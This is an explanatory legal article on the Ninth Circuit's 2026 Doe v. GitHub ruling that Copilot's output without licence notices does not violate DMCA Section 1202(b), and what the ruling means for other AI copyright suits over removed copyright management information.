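# Consequences of the Doe v. GitHub DMCA ruling for other generative AI copyright lawsuits

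## What is a claim for removing copyright information, and why is it brought against AI developers?

In *Doe v. GitHub*, filed in 2022, a group of programmers sued the code-hosting site GitHub, its owner Microsoft and the AI developer OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that suggests blocks of code and was trained on the public code on GitHub. The programmers had published their work under open-source licences, which let anyone reuse it on certain conditions. One of the most common conditions is that the author's name and copyright notice stay attached. The programmers allege that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code without the name and notice. On 16 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held, in Judge Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), that this allegation does not amount to a violation of Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

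Ordinary copyright law protects a work, and Section 1202(b) protects the label on it, known as copyright management information (CMI). News publishers, music publishers, visual artists and book authors have accused AI developers of removing CMI from their works, so a ruling on programmers' claims also matters for theirs.

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998 with online piracy in mind. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a student note in the Stanford Law Review, traces its rules on copyright management information (CMI) to a 1995 report by a Clinton administration working group. The internet let people make perfect copies of copies, so once one copy lost its notice, everyone who received a copy made from it got the work without knowing who owned it or on what terms they could use it. The rules were meant for people who share files, and much of the current litigation is about how to apply them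 to a machine that generates text one word at a time.

### What the statute forbids

The definition of CMI in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* is broad. It takes in the title of a work, the names of its author and copyright owner, the information in a copyright notice, the terms and conditions for using the work, and any identifying numbers, symbols or links that point to these things. For some works it also covers the names of performers, writers and directors. The information has to accompany copies, performances or displays of the work, and digital form counts. On a news site, that means the headline, the byline, the publisher's name, the copyright line at the foot of the page and the link to the terms of use. In a code file it is usually the block of licence text at the top. An owner who never put any CMI on or next to the work has nothing to sue over, as the copyright lawyer Burns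 warns in *Registration Needed, or Not?*

Section 1202(b) forbids three kinds of conduct:

1. Intentionally removing or altering CMI. Someone who crops a photographer's name out of the corner of a picture does this.
2. Distributing CMI while knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority. A website does this if it sends out the picture with a credit line that it knows someone has doctored.
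3. Distributing or publicly performing works while knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without authority. A website that sends out the cropped picture, knowing about the crop, does this.

Lawyers refer to the three prohibitions by paragraph number, as (b)(1), (b)(2) and (b)(3). The AI cases mostly concern removing copyright information, under (b)(1), and distributing works from which it has been removed, under (b)(3). None of the three applies if the copyright owner or the law authorised the act, so a licence to remove the notice defeats the claim.

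### Two states of mind

Copyright infringement is a strict-liability wrong, so a person who copies without permission is liable even if they did not know they were doing anything wrong. A CMI plaintiff, however, must prove what courts call "double scienter" (scienter means guilty knowledge).

The claim requires, in part, that a defendant accused of removing copyright management information (CMI) did so intentionally, and that a defendant accused of distributing works stripped of it knew the CMI had been removed without authorisation.

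The defendant must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. (Reasonable grounds are enough only in a civil suit. A prosecutor has to show actual knowledge.) Removing a byline is therefore not unlawful on its own. The plaintiff has to show that the missing byline makes it easier for the defendant or somebody else to infringe, or hides their infringement. The link need not be certain. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025), filed by two digital-rights groups supporting GitHub, quotes the Ninth Circuit's test from *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), under which the plaintiff needs evidence from which one can infer that future infringement is likely.

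Commentators disagree about how hard these requirements are to meet in practice. Bersh collects New York decisions in which the judge inferred intent from little more than the removal itself. Burns, who advises people whose works others have copied, cautions that the mental element makes a CMI claim more complicated to prove. Neither view is easy to apply to AI developers. A company that runs every web page through the same software can argue that it wanted clean text and never thought about bylines, but the plaintiff can respond that the company chose the software and knew what it did.

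### One article, from web page to chatbot answer

Suppose a news site publishes an investigation into a city's water supply. The page includes a headline, the names of the reporter and publisher, a copyright notice and a link to the terms of use.

An AI developer's crawler downloads the whole page. To prepare it for training, the developer runs a program that keeps the running text and discards the menus and advertisements. If the program also discards the byline and copyright line, the developer has a copy of the article without its CMI. Training then passes the text through the model as a sequence of word fragments and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to better predict each fragment from the ones before it. Bersh calls the separation of CMI from its source a necessary part of this process, because training breaks up everything in the file, including any CMI.

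Months later, someone asks the chatbot about the city's water. The answer includes four paragraphs of the investigation, word for word, with no mention of the reporter or the publisher.

Under the *input theory*, a developer violates Section 1202(b) by removing CMI from copies of works while preparing or using them as training data. In the water example, this alleged violation happens before the chatbot exists, so it does not depend on anyone asking a question. Under the *output theory*, a developer violates Section 1202(b) when its model produces copyrighted material without the CMI. The alleged violation in the example is then the chatbot's answer, even if the training file kept every byline.

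The input theory is hard to prove because outsiders cannot see the training files. Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) describes how two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, tried to get around this by pointing to "approximations" of OpenAI's unpublished training sets in which their articles appeared without CMI. They also argued that if ChatGPT had learned from articles with the CMI intact, it would include that information in its answers. The second argument is weak, since a model could train on bylines and still leave them out of an answer. The same reasoning can also help defendants. In a suit by music publishers against the AI developer Anthropic, Bersh notes, a California judge observed in 2025 that some answers did credit the lyrics, which arguably undermined the claim that Anthropic had removed CMI by design.

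Evidence for the output theory is easy to get, because the plaintiff can print out the model's answer. It is harder to meet the legal requirement that someone "removed" copyright management information (CMI), because it is not obvious that anyone removes anything when a model generates text that never had a byline. The Ninth Circuit rejected the GitHub programmers' claim on this ground.

Plaintiffs often plead both theories together. The programmers' brief to the Ninth Circuit, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), has separate headings for removing CMI from their licensed code and for knowingly distributing copies without it. The news organisation The Intercept accused OpenAI and Microsoft of stripping CMI from articles in the training sets and of "regurgitating" parts of them without it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), a New York federal judge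 let the removal claim against OpenAI go ahead and dismissed the distribution claim. Raw Story and AlterNet relied on the input theory alone, as did a 3D artist who accused Meta of removing CMI from art that it used for training. A California judge dismissed the artist's suit but let the artist amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

### Why plaintiffs bring it

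A CMI claim can succeed where an infringement claim would fail, and vice versa. Someone who pirates a novel but leaves the title page in place infringes copyright without violating Section 1202(b). Someone who has permission to copy a work, but not to remove the author's name, may violate Section 1202(b) without infringing copyright. The case brought by the programmers suing GitHub roughly fits this second situation. They had licensed the public to copy their code, and they say they lost credit for it. Their suit includes breach of contract claims and a CMI claim, but no infringement claim. Raw Story and AlterNet brought only a CMI claim.

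One practical reason to bring a claim over copyright management information (CMI) is that it may not require registration. Under Section 411(a), in the U.S. Code's *Registration and civil infringement actions*, the owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until they have registered the copyright, which takes an application, a fee and a deposited copy. Most courts that have considered the question do not apply this rule to CMI claims. In *Diamondback v. Repeat Precision*, a 2019 case, a federal trial court in Texas reasoned that Section 411(a) governs civil actions "for infringement", while a CMI suit is about removing or altering information. Section 1202(b) mentions infringement only as part of what the defendant must have known. Likelihood of Confusion's *Copyright registration still not everything* reprints the passage, in which the judge cites four more trial courts that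 agree and one contrary ruling, from Pennsylvania in 2012, that gave no analysis. The majority view is therefore well supported, but by trial courts. It may determine whether a programmer who has never registered anything, or a publisher that puts out dozens of articles a day, sues at all.

Plaintiffs also have a financial reason to bring the claim. Under Section 1203 of Title 17, a successful plaintiff may choose either actual damages plus the violator's profits or statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. The court sets statutory damages at between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of Section 1202. Statutory damages for infringement start at $750 and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, but they are awarded per work, however many times the defendant copied it, rather than per violation as CMI damages are.

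Bersh's example of the difference is *GC2 v. International Game Technology*, an Illinois case about two games. The jury counted 696 violations because the defendants had repeatedly uploaded several versions of the material, and the court awarded the minimum for each, a total of $1.74 million. The maximum for wilful infringement of two works would have been $300,000. Counting violations does not always favour the plaintiff. Courts generally count the defendant's separate acts, so another court found a single violation where one transmission had reached more than 1,000 recipients. A great deal of money therefore depends on how courts count the acts of a company that strips copyright information from a million articles in one automated run.

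The court may reduce or cancel the award if the violator shows that it was not aware, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law. It may triple the award against a defendant who violates the section again within three years of a judgment. It may also issue an injunction and, in a final judgment, order the modification or destruction of a product involved in the violation. This last power poses a risk to owners of AI models, even if courts are unlikely to use it.

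Plaintiffs also hope to avoid fair use, the main defence AI developers rely on, which permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Bersh finds that courts have generally not treated it as a defence to CMI claims. The contrary view also has support, including a June 2025 ruling for Meta in California. On that view, copying that qualifies as fair use is not infringement, so removing the CMI could not have facilitated infringement. EFF and Public Knowledge object to the whole strategy. They argue that Congress meant to reinforce existing copyrights, not create a separate right to credit, and that the threat of large, unpredictable awards pushes defendants to settle claims they might have beaten.

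### How these cases move through the courts

Federal lawsuits begin in district courts, which are the trial courts. The courts of appeals sit above them, and most cover a region called a circuit. The Ninth Circuit covers California and eight other western states, and the Second Circuit covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A court of appeals' published ruling is *binding precedent* for every district court in its circuit. Elsewhere it is *persuasive precedent*, which judges may follow if it convinces them. A district court's ruling binds no other court, so the Texas judge in *Diamondback* was free to disregard the Pennsylvania ruling.

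Early in a case, a defendant can file a *motion to dismiss*, which asks the court to end a claim because the alleged facts, even if true, would not show that the defendant broke the law. The GitHub ruling came at this stage, so no court has yet made findings about what Copilot does or how often it does it. If a claim survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. Either side may then ask for *summary judgment*, a ruling without trial on the evidence gathered, where no material fact is in dispute. A publisher's allegation that OpenAI deleted bylines on purpose may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but the publisher needs evidence of it at summary judgment.

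A plaintiff must first have *standing*. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff has to show an injury that is "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent", as quoted by Sookman (2024) in *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI*. A high enough risk of future injury can qualify. Congress can allow statutory damages without proof of how much a plaintiff lost, but the plaintiff must still have been harmed or be at real risk of harm. Whether removing a byline harms anyone is open to question when the public will never open the file. In November 2024 a New York district judge dismissed Raw Story's suit because it had not shown such an injury. By Sookman's account, this was the first time a court had dismissed a CMI claim on that ground. The Ninth Circuit found that the GitHub programmers did have standing, because they faced a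 substantial risk of injury, but ruled against them on the statute. On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit set aside the Raw Story dismissal and sent the case back to the district court, as McDermott (2026) reported in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*.

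## What did the Ninth Circuit decide in Doe v. GitHub?

The Ninth Circuit took the case to settle whether a claim over missing copyright management information (CMI) fails unless the copy without the CMI is identical to the original work. Trial judges had disagreed about this *identicality requirement*, and the judge in this case had applied it to dismiss the programmers' CMI claim. The Ninth Circuit also ruled against the programmers, but for a reason that has little to do with how closely Copilot's code matches theirs.

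### Three complaints, three rulings

The programmers sued in November 2022 in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, where the case went to Judge Jon Tigar. They are suing anonymously, as J. Doe 1 to 5, and hope to represent a class of programmers in the same position. Because their licences were so open, they could not bring some of the direct infringement claims that other owners of training data had brought, according to the law firm Skadden's note on the case, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024). Besides the CMI and contract claims, they brought several others, including interference with their contracts and violation of California's consumer privacy statute.

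Tigar first ruled in May 2023. He found that the threat that the companies could use the programmers' code was enough for standing, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. He dismissed the claims of fraud, negligence, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and privacy violations, but let the programmers rewrite them. He dismissed a conspiracy claim permanently. He also dismissed two of the CMI claims, at least temporarily. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* identifies these as the claims under Section 1202(a), which covers false CMI, and Section 1202(b)(2), which covers distributing altered CMI. Law360 reports that Tigar refused to throw out the bulk of the suit, while Knowing Machines reports that he dismissed most of the claims. Both descriptions are fair, because the programmers lost more claims than they kept but kept the most important ones: removal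 of CMI under (b)(1), distribution of works without it under (b)(3), and breach of contract.

The plaintiffs' amended complaint made eight claims, which Tigar listed in the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). One was the DMCA claim, two were for breach of contract, and the other five were state-law claims such as negligence and unjust enrichment. The order, which WIPO's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) dates to 22 January 2024, dismissed most of the state-law claims under Section 301 of the Copyright Act. That section displaces state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. Courthouse News quotes Tigar's finding that the dismissed claims "principally concern the unauthorized reproduction of their code".

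The same order dismissed the CMI claim, again with permission to amend. The programmers had alleged in their new complaint that Copilot's output was often a modification of their licensed work. Copyright plaintiffs naturally allege this, since copyright covers adaptations as well as exact copies, but under an identicality requirement the programmers had come close to conceding the claim.

The programmers tried once more, and on 24 June 2024 Tigar dismissed the claims under (b)(1) and (b)(3) with prejudice, so they could not amend them again. The contract claims survived. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) explains that Tigar read Ninth Circuit law as covering identical copies but not substantially similar ones. According to a passage quoted by Law360, the programmers had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing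 an identical copy of any work". They did have examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their own code, but these failed Tigar's test because they were not identical.

### The disagreement over identical copies

Other judges would have let the claim continue. The law firm Venable (2024) cites decisions in the Southern District of Texas and in Nevada that did not require an identical copy, and LexBlog also cites a New York case, *Fischer v. Forrest*. Nevada is in the Ninth Circuit, so until the appeal, the outcome on this issue could depend on whether a programmer sued in Oakland or Las Vegas.

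Suppose a programmer publishes a function for sorting dates, with a licence notice at the top. A rival downloads the file, deletes the notice, renames two variables and publishes the result. Under a strict identicality requirement, the rival has not violated Section 1202(b), because the two files now differ.

That result is the best argument against the requirement. Section 1202(b) prohibits removing CMI and does not contain the word "identical." The rival plainly removed some CMI, and renaming the variables afterwards did not restore it. A CMI defendant must at least have had reason to know that the removal would help or hide an infringement, and a copy can infringe even if it is only substantially similar. So it would be strange for Congress to prohibit conduct that assists infringement and then let anyone avoid liability by changing one character.

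Suppose a second rival reads the function, closes the file and writes a similar function without crediting anybody. This may infringe copyright, but it is hard to say that the second rival removed a notice, because the new file never had one. Judges who required identical copies were mostly trying to exclude cases like this. In *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal*, a 2020 case about jewellery designs, a California federal judge dismissed a CMI claim because the defendant had made similar pieces, not identical copies with the engraved CMI removed. Without such a limit, almost every infringement suit over a similar work would also become a CMI suit, with statutory damages of at least $2,500 per violation, since infringers seldom credit the people they copy.

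Both arguments are good, and they are compatible. The first rival should be liable and the second should not, because only the first deleted the notice. Whether the files are identical is a rough proxy for whether a notice was deleted. The defendant probably started from the original if the two files match exactly, and a judge has less reason to think so if they differ. But the example of the renamed variables shows how easily that inference goes wrong.

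In a Stanford Law Review note published in March 2026, while the appeal was pending, Bersh defends the identicality requirement on other grounds and only for large language models. Bersh worries that the intent element no longer limits the statute, and that with a language model the violation itself may be enough to establish intent. An identicality requirement would restore a limit by making developers liable only where the output exactly matches the training data. Bersh argues that in those cases the removal is clear and the developer could have avoided it by technical means.

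Bersh supports the proposal by pointing to section 1202(e), the exception for broadcasters. It excuses a broadcaster from liability for some analogue transmissions without CMI if keeping the information was not technically feasible or would have caused undue financial hardship, provided the broadcaster did not intend to assist infringement. The exception shows that Congress cared about what was practical, but it also weakens the proposal, because Congress wrote this exception into the statute and wrote none for software that generates text. The idea is sensible as a suggestion to Congress but harder to defend as a reading of the words "remove or alter", and the Ninth Circuit found a limit in those words without relying on Bersh's proposal.

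### How the question reached the Ninth Circuit

A party that loses one claim must usually wait for the whole case to end before appealing. Under Section 1292(b) of Title 28, however, a trial judge may certify an order for early appeal if it involves a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement, and if an immediate answer could end the case sooner. The court of appeals can still refuse to hear the appeal.

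Tigar certified the June order for appeal on 27 September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders*, he called identicality a "controlling question of law" and noted that district courts were divided. The defence opposed the appeal and argued that there was no substantial ground for disagreement, which was difficult to maintain given the Texas and Nevada decisions. Judges Thomas and Tallman granted permission in a short Ninth Circuit *Order*, which Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025) dates to 19 December 2024. *Do As I Say, Not As I Code* (2025) notes that the trial court proceedings were on hold in the meantime.

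The question on appeal was whether Sections 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3) "impose an 'identicality' requirement", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The programmers filed their opening brief in April 2025. The Authors Guild and associations of book, news and scientific publishers supported them, which suggests that many other copyright owners had an interest in the answer.

In July 2025 the companies changed their argument. They called the identicality requirement a straw man and argued that Section 1202(b) requires someone to have removed or altered CMI from an existing work, which Copilot does not do. The programmers' lawyers replied in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2025) that the companies had conceded the identicality issue. They had a point, but it did not help the programmers much. A court of appeals that accepts an early appeal reviews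 the trial judge's order and may affirm it for a different reason, so the companies could abandon Tigar's reasoning and still defend his order.

A panel of three judges heard argument in San Francisco on 11 February 2026. They were sceptical of the programmers' case, according to *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical panel* (Miller and Robertson, 2026). *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes the judges asking how to draw the proper legal lines for a tool that learns from code with authors' names attached, a question they seem to have found difficult.

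### The programmers had standing

Judge Miller wrote the opinion of 16 September 2026 for a panel that included Judge Thomas and Stanley Blumenfeld, a visiting trial judge. The panel first had to decide whether the programmers could sue. The companies argued that they could not, because code that Copilot might produce one day has not injured anyone. Miller does describe the claim as conditional. The programmers fear that Copilot may repeat their work without crediting them, and their legal argument is about what would follow "were that to happen".

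The court held that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, which is enough. Their complaint alleged generally that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of code from its training data, and that this possibility "is only increasing as the model scales". It also included the near-verbatim examples of the named programmers' own code. These examples probably matter more than the general allegation, because a tool that occasionally repeats somebody's code does not obviously endanger any particular person among the millions with projects on GitHub.

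The court could find that the programmers had standing and still reject their claim, because a court deciding standing assumes that the plaintiff's view of the law is correct. If leaving out the notice were a violation, the programmers would be at real risk of suffering one, so they had standing. They lost on the separate question of whether it is a violation.

The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm can give a plaintiff standing to seek an injunction but not, by itself, damages. A plaintiff who wants the $2,500 minimum therefore needs an injury that has already happened.

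### Why the output theory failed

The court considered only one theory under the statute, the output theory, which concerns what Copilot produces. It rejected that theory based on the meaning of "remove or alter". To remove a notice, someone has to take it off a copy that has one. Miller wrote that, by the programmers' own account, Copilot and Codex (the OpenAI model behind it) "create new works that never contained that information".

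The case was still at the motion to dismiss, so the court took its description of Copilot from the complaint. The programmers had described a large language model that finds statistical patterns in code and answers a prompt with the "most statistically likely completion". On that description, Copilot composes code piece by piece rather than opening a stored file and cutting off the licence. The date-sorting function may come out looking just like the original, but at no point does Copilot take a copy with a notice and remove the notice.

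So the programmers, who had alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies, would have lost even with the evidence that Tigar found missing. Before the ruling, LexBlog had predicted that a win for GitHub would reassure AI companies because their models' outputs are generally not identical to the training data, but the court's reason for rejecting the claim does not depend on whether outputs are identical.

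A fair objection to this reasoning is that if a model can reproduce 40 lines exactly, it is closer to a photocopier than to a programmer who writes something new, and calling its output a "new work" hides the copying. If someone taped over the part of a photocopier's glass where the notice goes, every copy would be a new sheet of paper that never had a notice on it, but most people would still say that person had removed the notice.

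The photocopier, though, has the original under its lid, while Copilot may not have the original file when it answers a prompt, only the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who wants to press the comparison therefore has to show that a copy with a notice existed at an earlier stage and that the company removed the notice. This returns the argument to the preparation of the training data and to the input theory.

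### What the court said about identicality

The court held that plaintiffs must allege that the defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". Under this rule, which CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes, a claim fails if it rests on "merely alleging that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI", with no facts to show that anyone removed or altered it. The court did not hold that only identical copies count.

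This test differs from Tigar's, and either one can be met when the other is not. The table shows how both apply to the date-sorting function. The court did not discuss these examples, but the answers in the last column follow from its rule.

| What the defendant does | Strict identicality requirement | Removal from an existing copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the file and deletes the notice | Claim can proceed | Claim can proceed |
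| Copies the file, deletes the notice and renames two variables | Claim fails | Claim can proceed |
| Writes a similar function without a notice | Claim fails | Claim fails |
| Generates the same 40 lines afresh, without a notice | Claim can proceed | Claim fails |

The point in the second row helps plaintiffs, because someone who strips a notice and then edits the work can no longer use the edits as a complete defence. The programmers lost their case on the point in the fourth row.

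According to CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, the court recognised that similarities between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI, and the decision does not automatically protect substantially similar works. CCIA had filed a brief supporting GitHub and welcomed the result, so it had no reason to exaggerate what plaintiffs can still argue.

Such evidence could work against a human defendant. If the rival's function contains the same misspelt comment and pointless variable as the original, the rival very likely started with the original file and removed the notice. The programmers could not use this reasoning against Copilot's output, because their complaint had already explained how Copilot came to produce similar code, and that process did not involve removing a notice.

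Relying on the statute's paragraph on distribution, (b)(3), does not easily avoid the problem, because the distributor must know that somebody removed or altered the CMI, and cannot know this if nobody did.

### The court did not rule on the input theory

The programmers also wanted to argue that the companies had stripped CMI from their code while preparing it for training. The court would not consider this input theory because the programmers had forfeited it by failing to raise it properly or in time. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they "had not sufficiently put the court on notice" that they wished to pursue it.

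The appeal had touched on the removal of CMI during training. One heading in the programmers' opening brief accused the companies of removing CMI from licensed code, and the companies responded that the programmers had no standing to challenge removal at the training stage and that the issue was moot in any case. But the accusation could refer to either training or Copilot's answers. Because the complaint described notices missing from the answers, and the parties fought at length over whether those answers matched the originals, most readers would think the case was only about the answers.

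The Ninth Circuit's forfeiture ruling concerns how these plaintiffs ran their case and does not decide whether developers may strip CMI from training data. For the programmers, the practical effect is much the same as a defeat, because the court affirmed Tigar's dismissal with prejudice of their DMCA claim.

### What is left of the case

Miller wrote that the suit had been "whittled down to three claims" by the time of the appeal. With the DMCA claim gone, two breach-of-contract claims remain before Tigar. One accuses the defendants of violating the open-source licences, and the other accuses them of selling licensed materials.

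The reason the programmers lost on the DMCA does not defeat their licence claim. The attribution condition covers any copy or derivative of the code, and someone can breach it by leaving out the notice, even if there was never one to remove. The programmers will still have to show that Copilot's output counts as a copy or derivative of their code, that the licences bind the companies, and what the breach cost them. Proving that loss will be difficult because they gave their code away, and contract law has no equivalent of the DMCA's $2,500 minimum.

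The DMCA ruling may not yet be final. The programmers had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and it is not clear whether they did. They have 90 days from the judgment, until 15 December 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to hear it. The Supreme Court can extend that deadline, and if the programmers made a timely request for rehearing, the 90 days would instead run from the day the Ninth Circuit refused it.

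## Which claims about AI output are now barred in the Ninth Circuit?

Unless the Supreme Court or the Ninth Circuit overturns the ruling, a plaintiff in the circuit's trial courts can no longer succeed on a CMI claim just by showing that a model wrote copyrighted text and left off the notice. But the holding is about Copilot as the programmers' complaint described it, and not all AI products produce text that way. A chatbot may copy from a web page it downloaded a second earlier, or other software may edit an answer before the user sees it. The ruling's effect on other products therefore has to be inferred.

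### Text generated from a model's parameters

The Ninth Circuit rejected the DMCA claim in the following situation, so it is clearly barred. A user asks a coding assistant for a function that sorts dates. Working only from its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, the model writes 40 lines that match a published file almost word for word but omit the licence notice.

A CMI claim fails even when the output exactly matches the original code, because no one has removed a notice. Miller ruled against the programmers despite their near-verbatim examples. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes the dispute as being about new code that was similar to the programmers' code, which makes the ruling sound narrower than it is. Verbatim output may still infringe copyright.

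The court therefore did not adopt Bersh's proposal to keep developers liable for exact matches. It also did not adopt the test suggested in a brief by Authors Alliance (2025), a group for authors who want their work to circulate widely. Under that test, Section 1202(b) covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations. Forty matching lines look more like an excerpt than an adaptation, so the claim would have had a better chance.

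Another plaintiff could try to plead different facts, such as that the model stores copies of the works it trained on. The artists suing the image-generation company Stability AI made a similar allegation, quoting its chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that can "recreate" them. Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California found their allegations sufficient for their infringement claims to proceed in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024).

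The artists' own figures limit the argument. According to their complaint, the training collection has five billion images, which leaves less than half a byte per image in a two-gigabyte file. The file cannot hold most of them, though it might hold some. Even with a stored copy, a plaintiff bringing a CMI claim would still have to show that the copy once had a notice and that somebody removed it.

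### Text copied from a live article

An AI search assistant, by contrast, answers a question about yesterday's council vote by searching the web, downloading a news article and adding its text to the model's prompt. If the answer then repeats four paragraphs without the byline, the company had a copy with the byline on its own computers moments earlier. This is much closer to photocopying the article. The company would struggle to argue that it held the page too briefly to have a copy, because in *MAI Systems v. Peak* (1993) the Ninth Circuit treated a program loaded into a computer's working memory as a copy.

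The assistant may use software, unseen by the user, that extracts the main text of the page and discards the rest before the model receives it. If that software discards the byline, it has removed CMI from a copy of an existing work, which is what the Ninth Circuit requires. We can therefore infer, fairly strongly, that the ruling should not block this claim.

Whether the claim is barred is much less certain if the model receives the whole page, including the byline, and does not repeat the byline in its output. The company can argue that the model wrote a new text and that the downloaded page still has its byline. The publisher can reply that the reader got the article without the reporter's name, so it makes no difference whether the software cut the name or skipped it. The court's phrase "never contained that information" helps the company, since the output never had a byline. But the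 court was describing a tool that did not have the original in its prompt, and a trial judge could reasonably limit the phrase to tools of that kind.

Some products may not hold a copy of the article. The newspaper publisher Emmerich sued Particle, the company behind the NewsBreak app, for showing Emmerich's articles inside a frame under Particle's own web addresses. Emmerich argued that its own addresses were CMI and that Particle had removed them. According to the Fifth Circuit, the trial court rejected Emmerich's claims, applying the Ninth Circuit's "server test", which depends on whether the defendant stores a copy of the work. Emmerich appealed to the Fifth Circuit, whose rulings do not bind courts in California. The test concerns the right to display a work, but a company that only frames a page could similarly argue that it has no copy from which to remove CMI. A company that feeds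 the article into a model cannot easily make that argument.

### A filter that deletes notices from answers

A developer can also run software that checks each answer after the model generates it. Suppose the model writes the date-sorting function with its licence notice, because the two often appeared together in training, and the software deletes the notice before the user sees it. The software has then removed the notice in the ordinary sense of the word.

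It is less clear that the filter removed the notice from a copy of an existing work. The developer would argue that the model's draft was itself a new work, and that the notice in it was just more predicted text. The programmer would argue that a word-for-word draft with the real author's notice on it is a copy however the computer made it. The Copyright Act supports the programmer, since it defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed "by any method". But the same argument could be made about Copilot's verbatim output, which the court called new. The ruling does not bar this claim, but the claim could still fail.

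The GitHub programmers alleged that Copilot used to reproduce some notices and that the companies then changed it so that it stopped. In May 2023 Judge Tigar found that they had properly alleged that the companies designed their programs to remove copyright management information (CMI) from the output, according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (2024). Their lawyer told the appeal judges in February 2026 that the companies had "trained these programs to ignore or remove the CMI", according to Courthouse News. The programmers still lost, probably because a model trained not to write notices leaves no notice to delete. If so, a plaintiff needs to allege that software cuts a notice out of finished text, and a standing instruction telling the model to omit notices would probably not count.

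An actual filter that deletes copyright notices would make intent easier to prove, because someone would have to write it deliberately. But it could also have an innocent purpose, since models sometimes attach the wrong person's name to code, and a developer might reasonably prefer no credit to false credit.

### Distributing copies that someone stripped earlier

Under (b)(3), the distributor does not have to be the person who removed the CMI. For example, if a contractor deletes the bylines from a collection of articles, and an AI company passes the files to a business partner knowing the bylines were deleted, the publisher has an ordinary claim about existing copies.

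The claim against the AI company very probably survives even if someone else removed the CMI, although this too is inference. In the passage that CCIA quotes, the opinion requires plaintiffs to allege that "defendants removed or altered CMI". Read literally, this would excuse every distributor who left the removal to someone else. But (b)(3) applies where CMI "has been removed", without specifying by whom, and a trial judge is unlikely to conclude that the Ninth Circuit nullified half of that paragraph in passing.

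A more ambitious version combines the input and output theories. A developer might strip the bylines from its training files, and its chatbot might later repeat one of the articles. The publisher would argue that the chatbot's answer distributes the work and that the developer knows the CMI was removed, having removed it itself. Paragraph (b)(3) gives this some support because it covers distributing "works" as well as "copies of works", and it does not expressly require the item distributed to be the one that was stripped. But the argument would bring back much of the liability that the Ninth Circuit refused to impose, and a judge could answer that nobody removed anything from the text the user received. Doe v. GitHub does not settle the point, because the programmers had forfeited their argument about the training data.

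Fair use may also defeat claims about existing copies, as it defeated the CMI claim in the Northern District of California case *Kadrey v. Meta*. A search company would still have to show that republishing four paragraphs of an article is fair use, which is a different question from whether training is fair use.

### Proving removal without seeing the software

Similarity to a copyrighted work can be circumstantial evidence that copyright management information was removed, but for AI output it is weak evidence on its own. A plaintiff also needs facts that would be hard to explain if the model had generated the text from its parameters.

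Timing is the most useful evidence. If a chatbot repeats an article published that morning, the model cannot have learned it in training, so some software must have fetched it. The publisher's server logs may show the company's crawler visiting the page seconds after someone asked the question. If, in repeated tests, an assistant reproduces the article's photo caption, dateline and correction but never its byline, it appears to run software that removes bylines. A partial copyright notice at the end of an answer also suggests removal software, though models produce broken notices without it too.

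The answer a user sees does not show exactly why a byline is missing. The software that extracted the text may have dropped it, a filter may have deleted it, or the model may not have written it. A complaint must show "more than a sheer possibility" that the defendant broke the law, a standard Orrick quotes in *Andersen*. In October 2023 Orrick had told the artists to identify what CMI their works carried, which defendants had stripped it and when. Artists can describe their own signatures, but to say which company's software removed them, and at what stage, they would need the companies' records. A plaintiff generally cannot demand those records until a claim has survived a motion to dismiss.

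Judges can make allowances for this. The 2024 order did not require the artists to list every registered work that the image generator Midjourney had trained on, partly because the datasets were so large. A plaintiff whose infringement claim survives can also use it to obtain the developer's records, then ask to add a CMI claim based on them. The programmers could not do this because they had no infringement claim.

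### How the artists' claims ended

The artists in *Andersen* lost their CMI claims because of what the models produced, although their complaint was mainly about training. They alleged that Stability AI copied images bearing watermarks, signatures and captions, and that its training process "is designed to remove or alter CMI". Stability cited Tigar's January 2024 ruling in the GitHub case and argued that it could not be liable for removing CMI during training, because the generated images were admittedly not identical to the training images.

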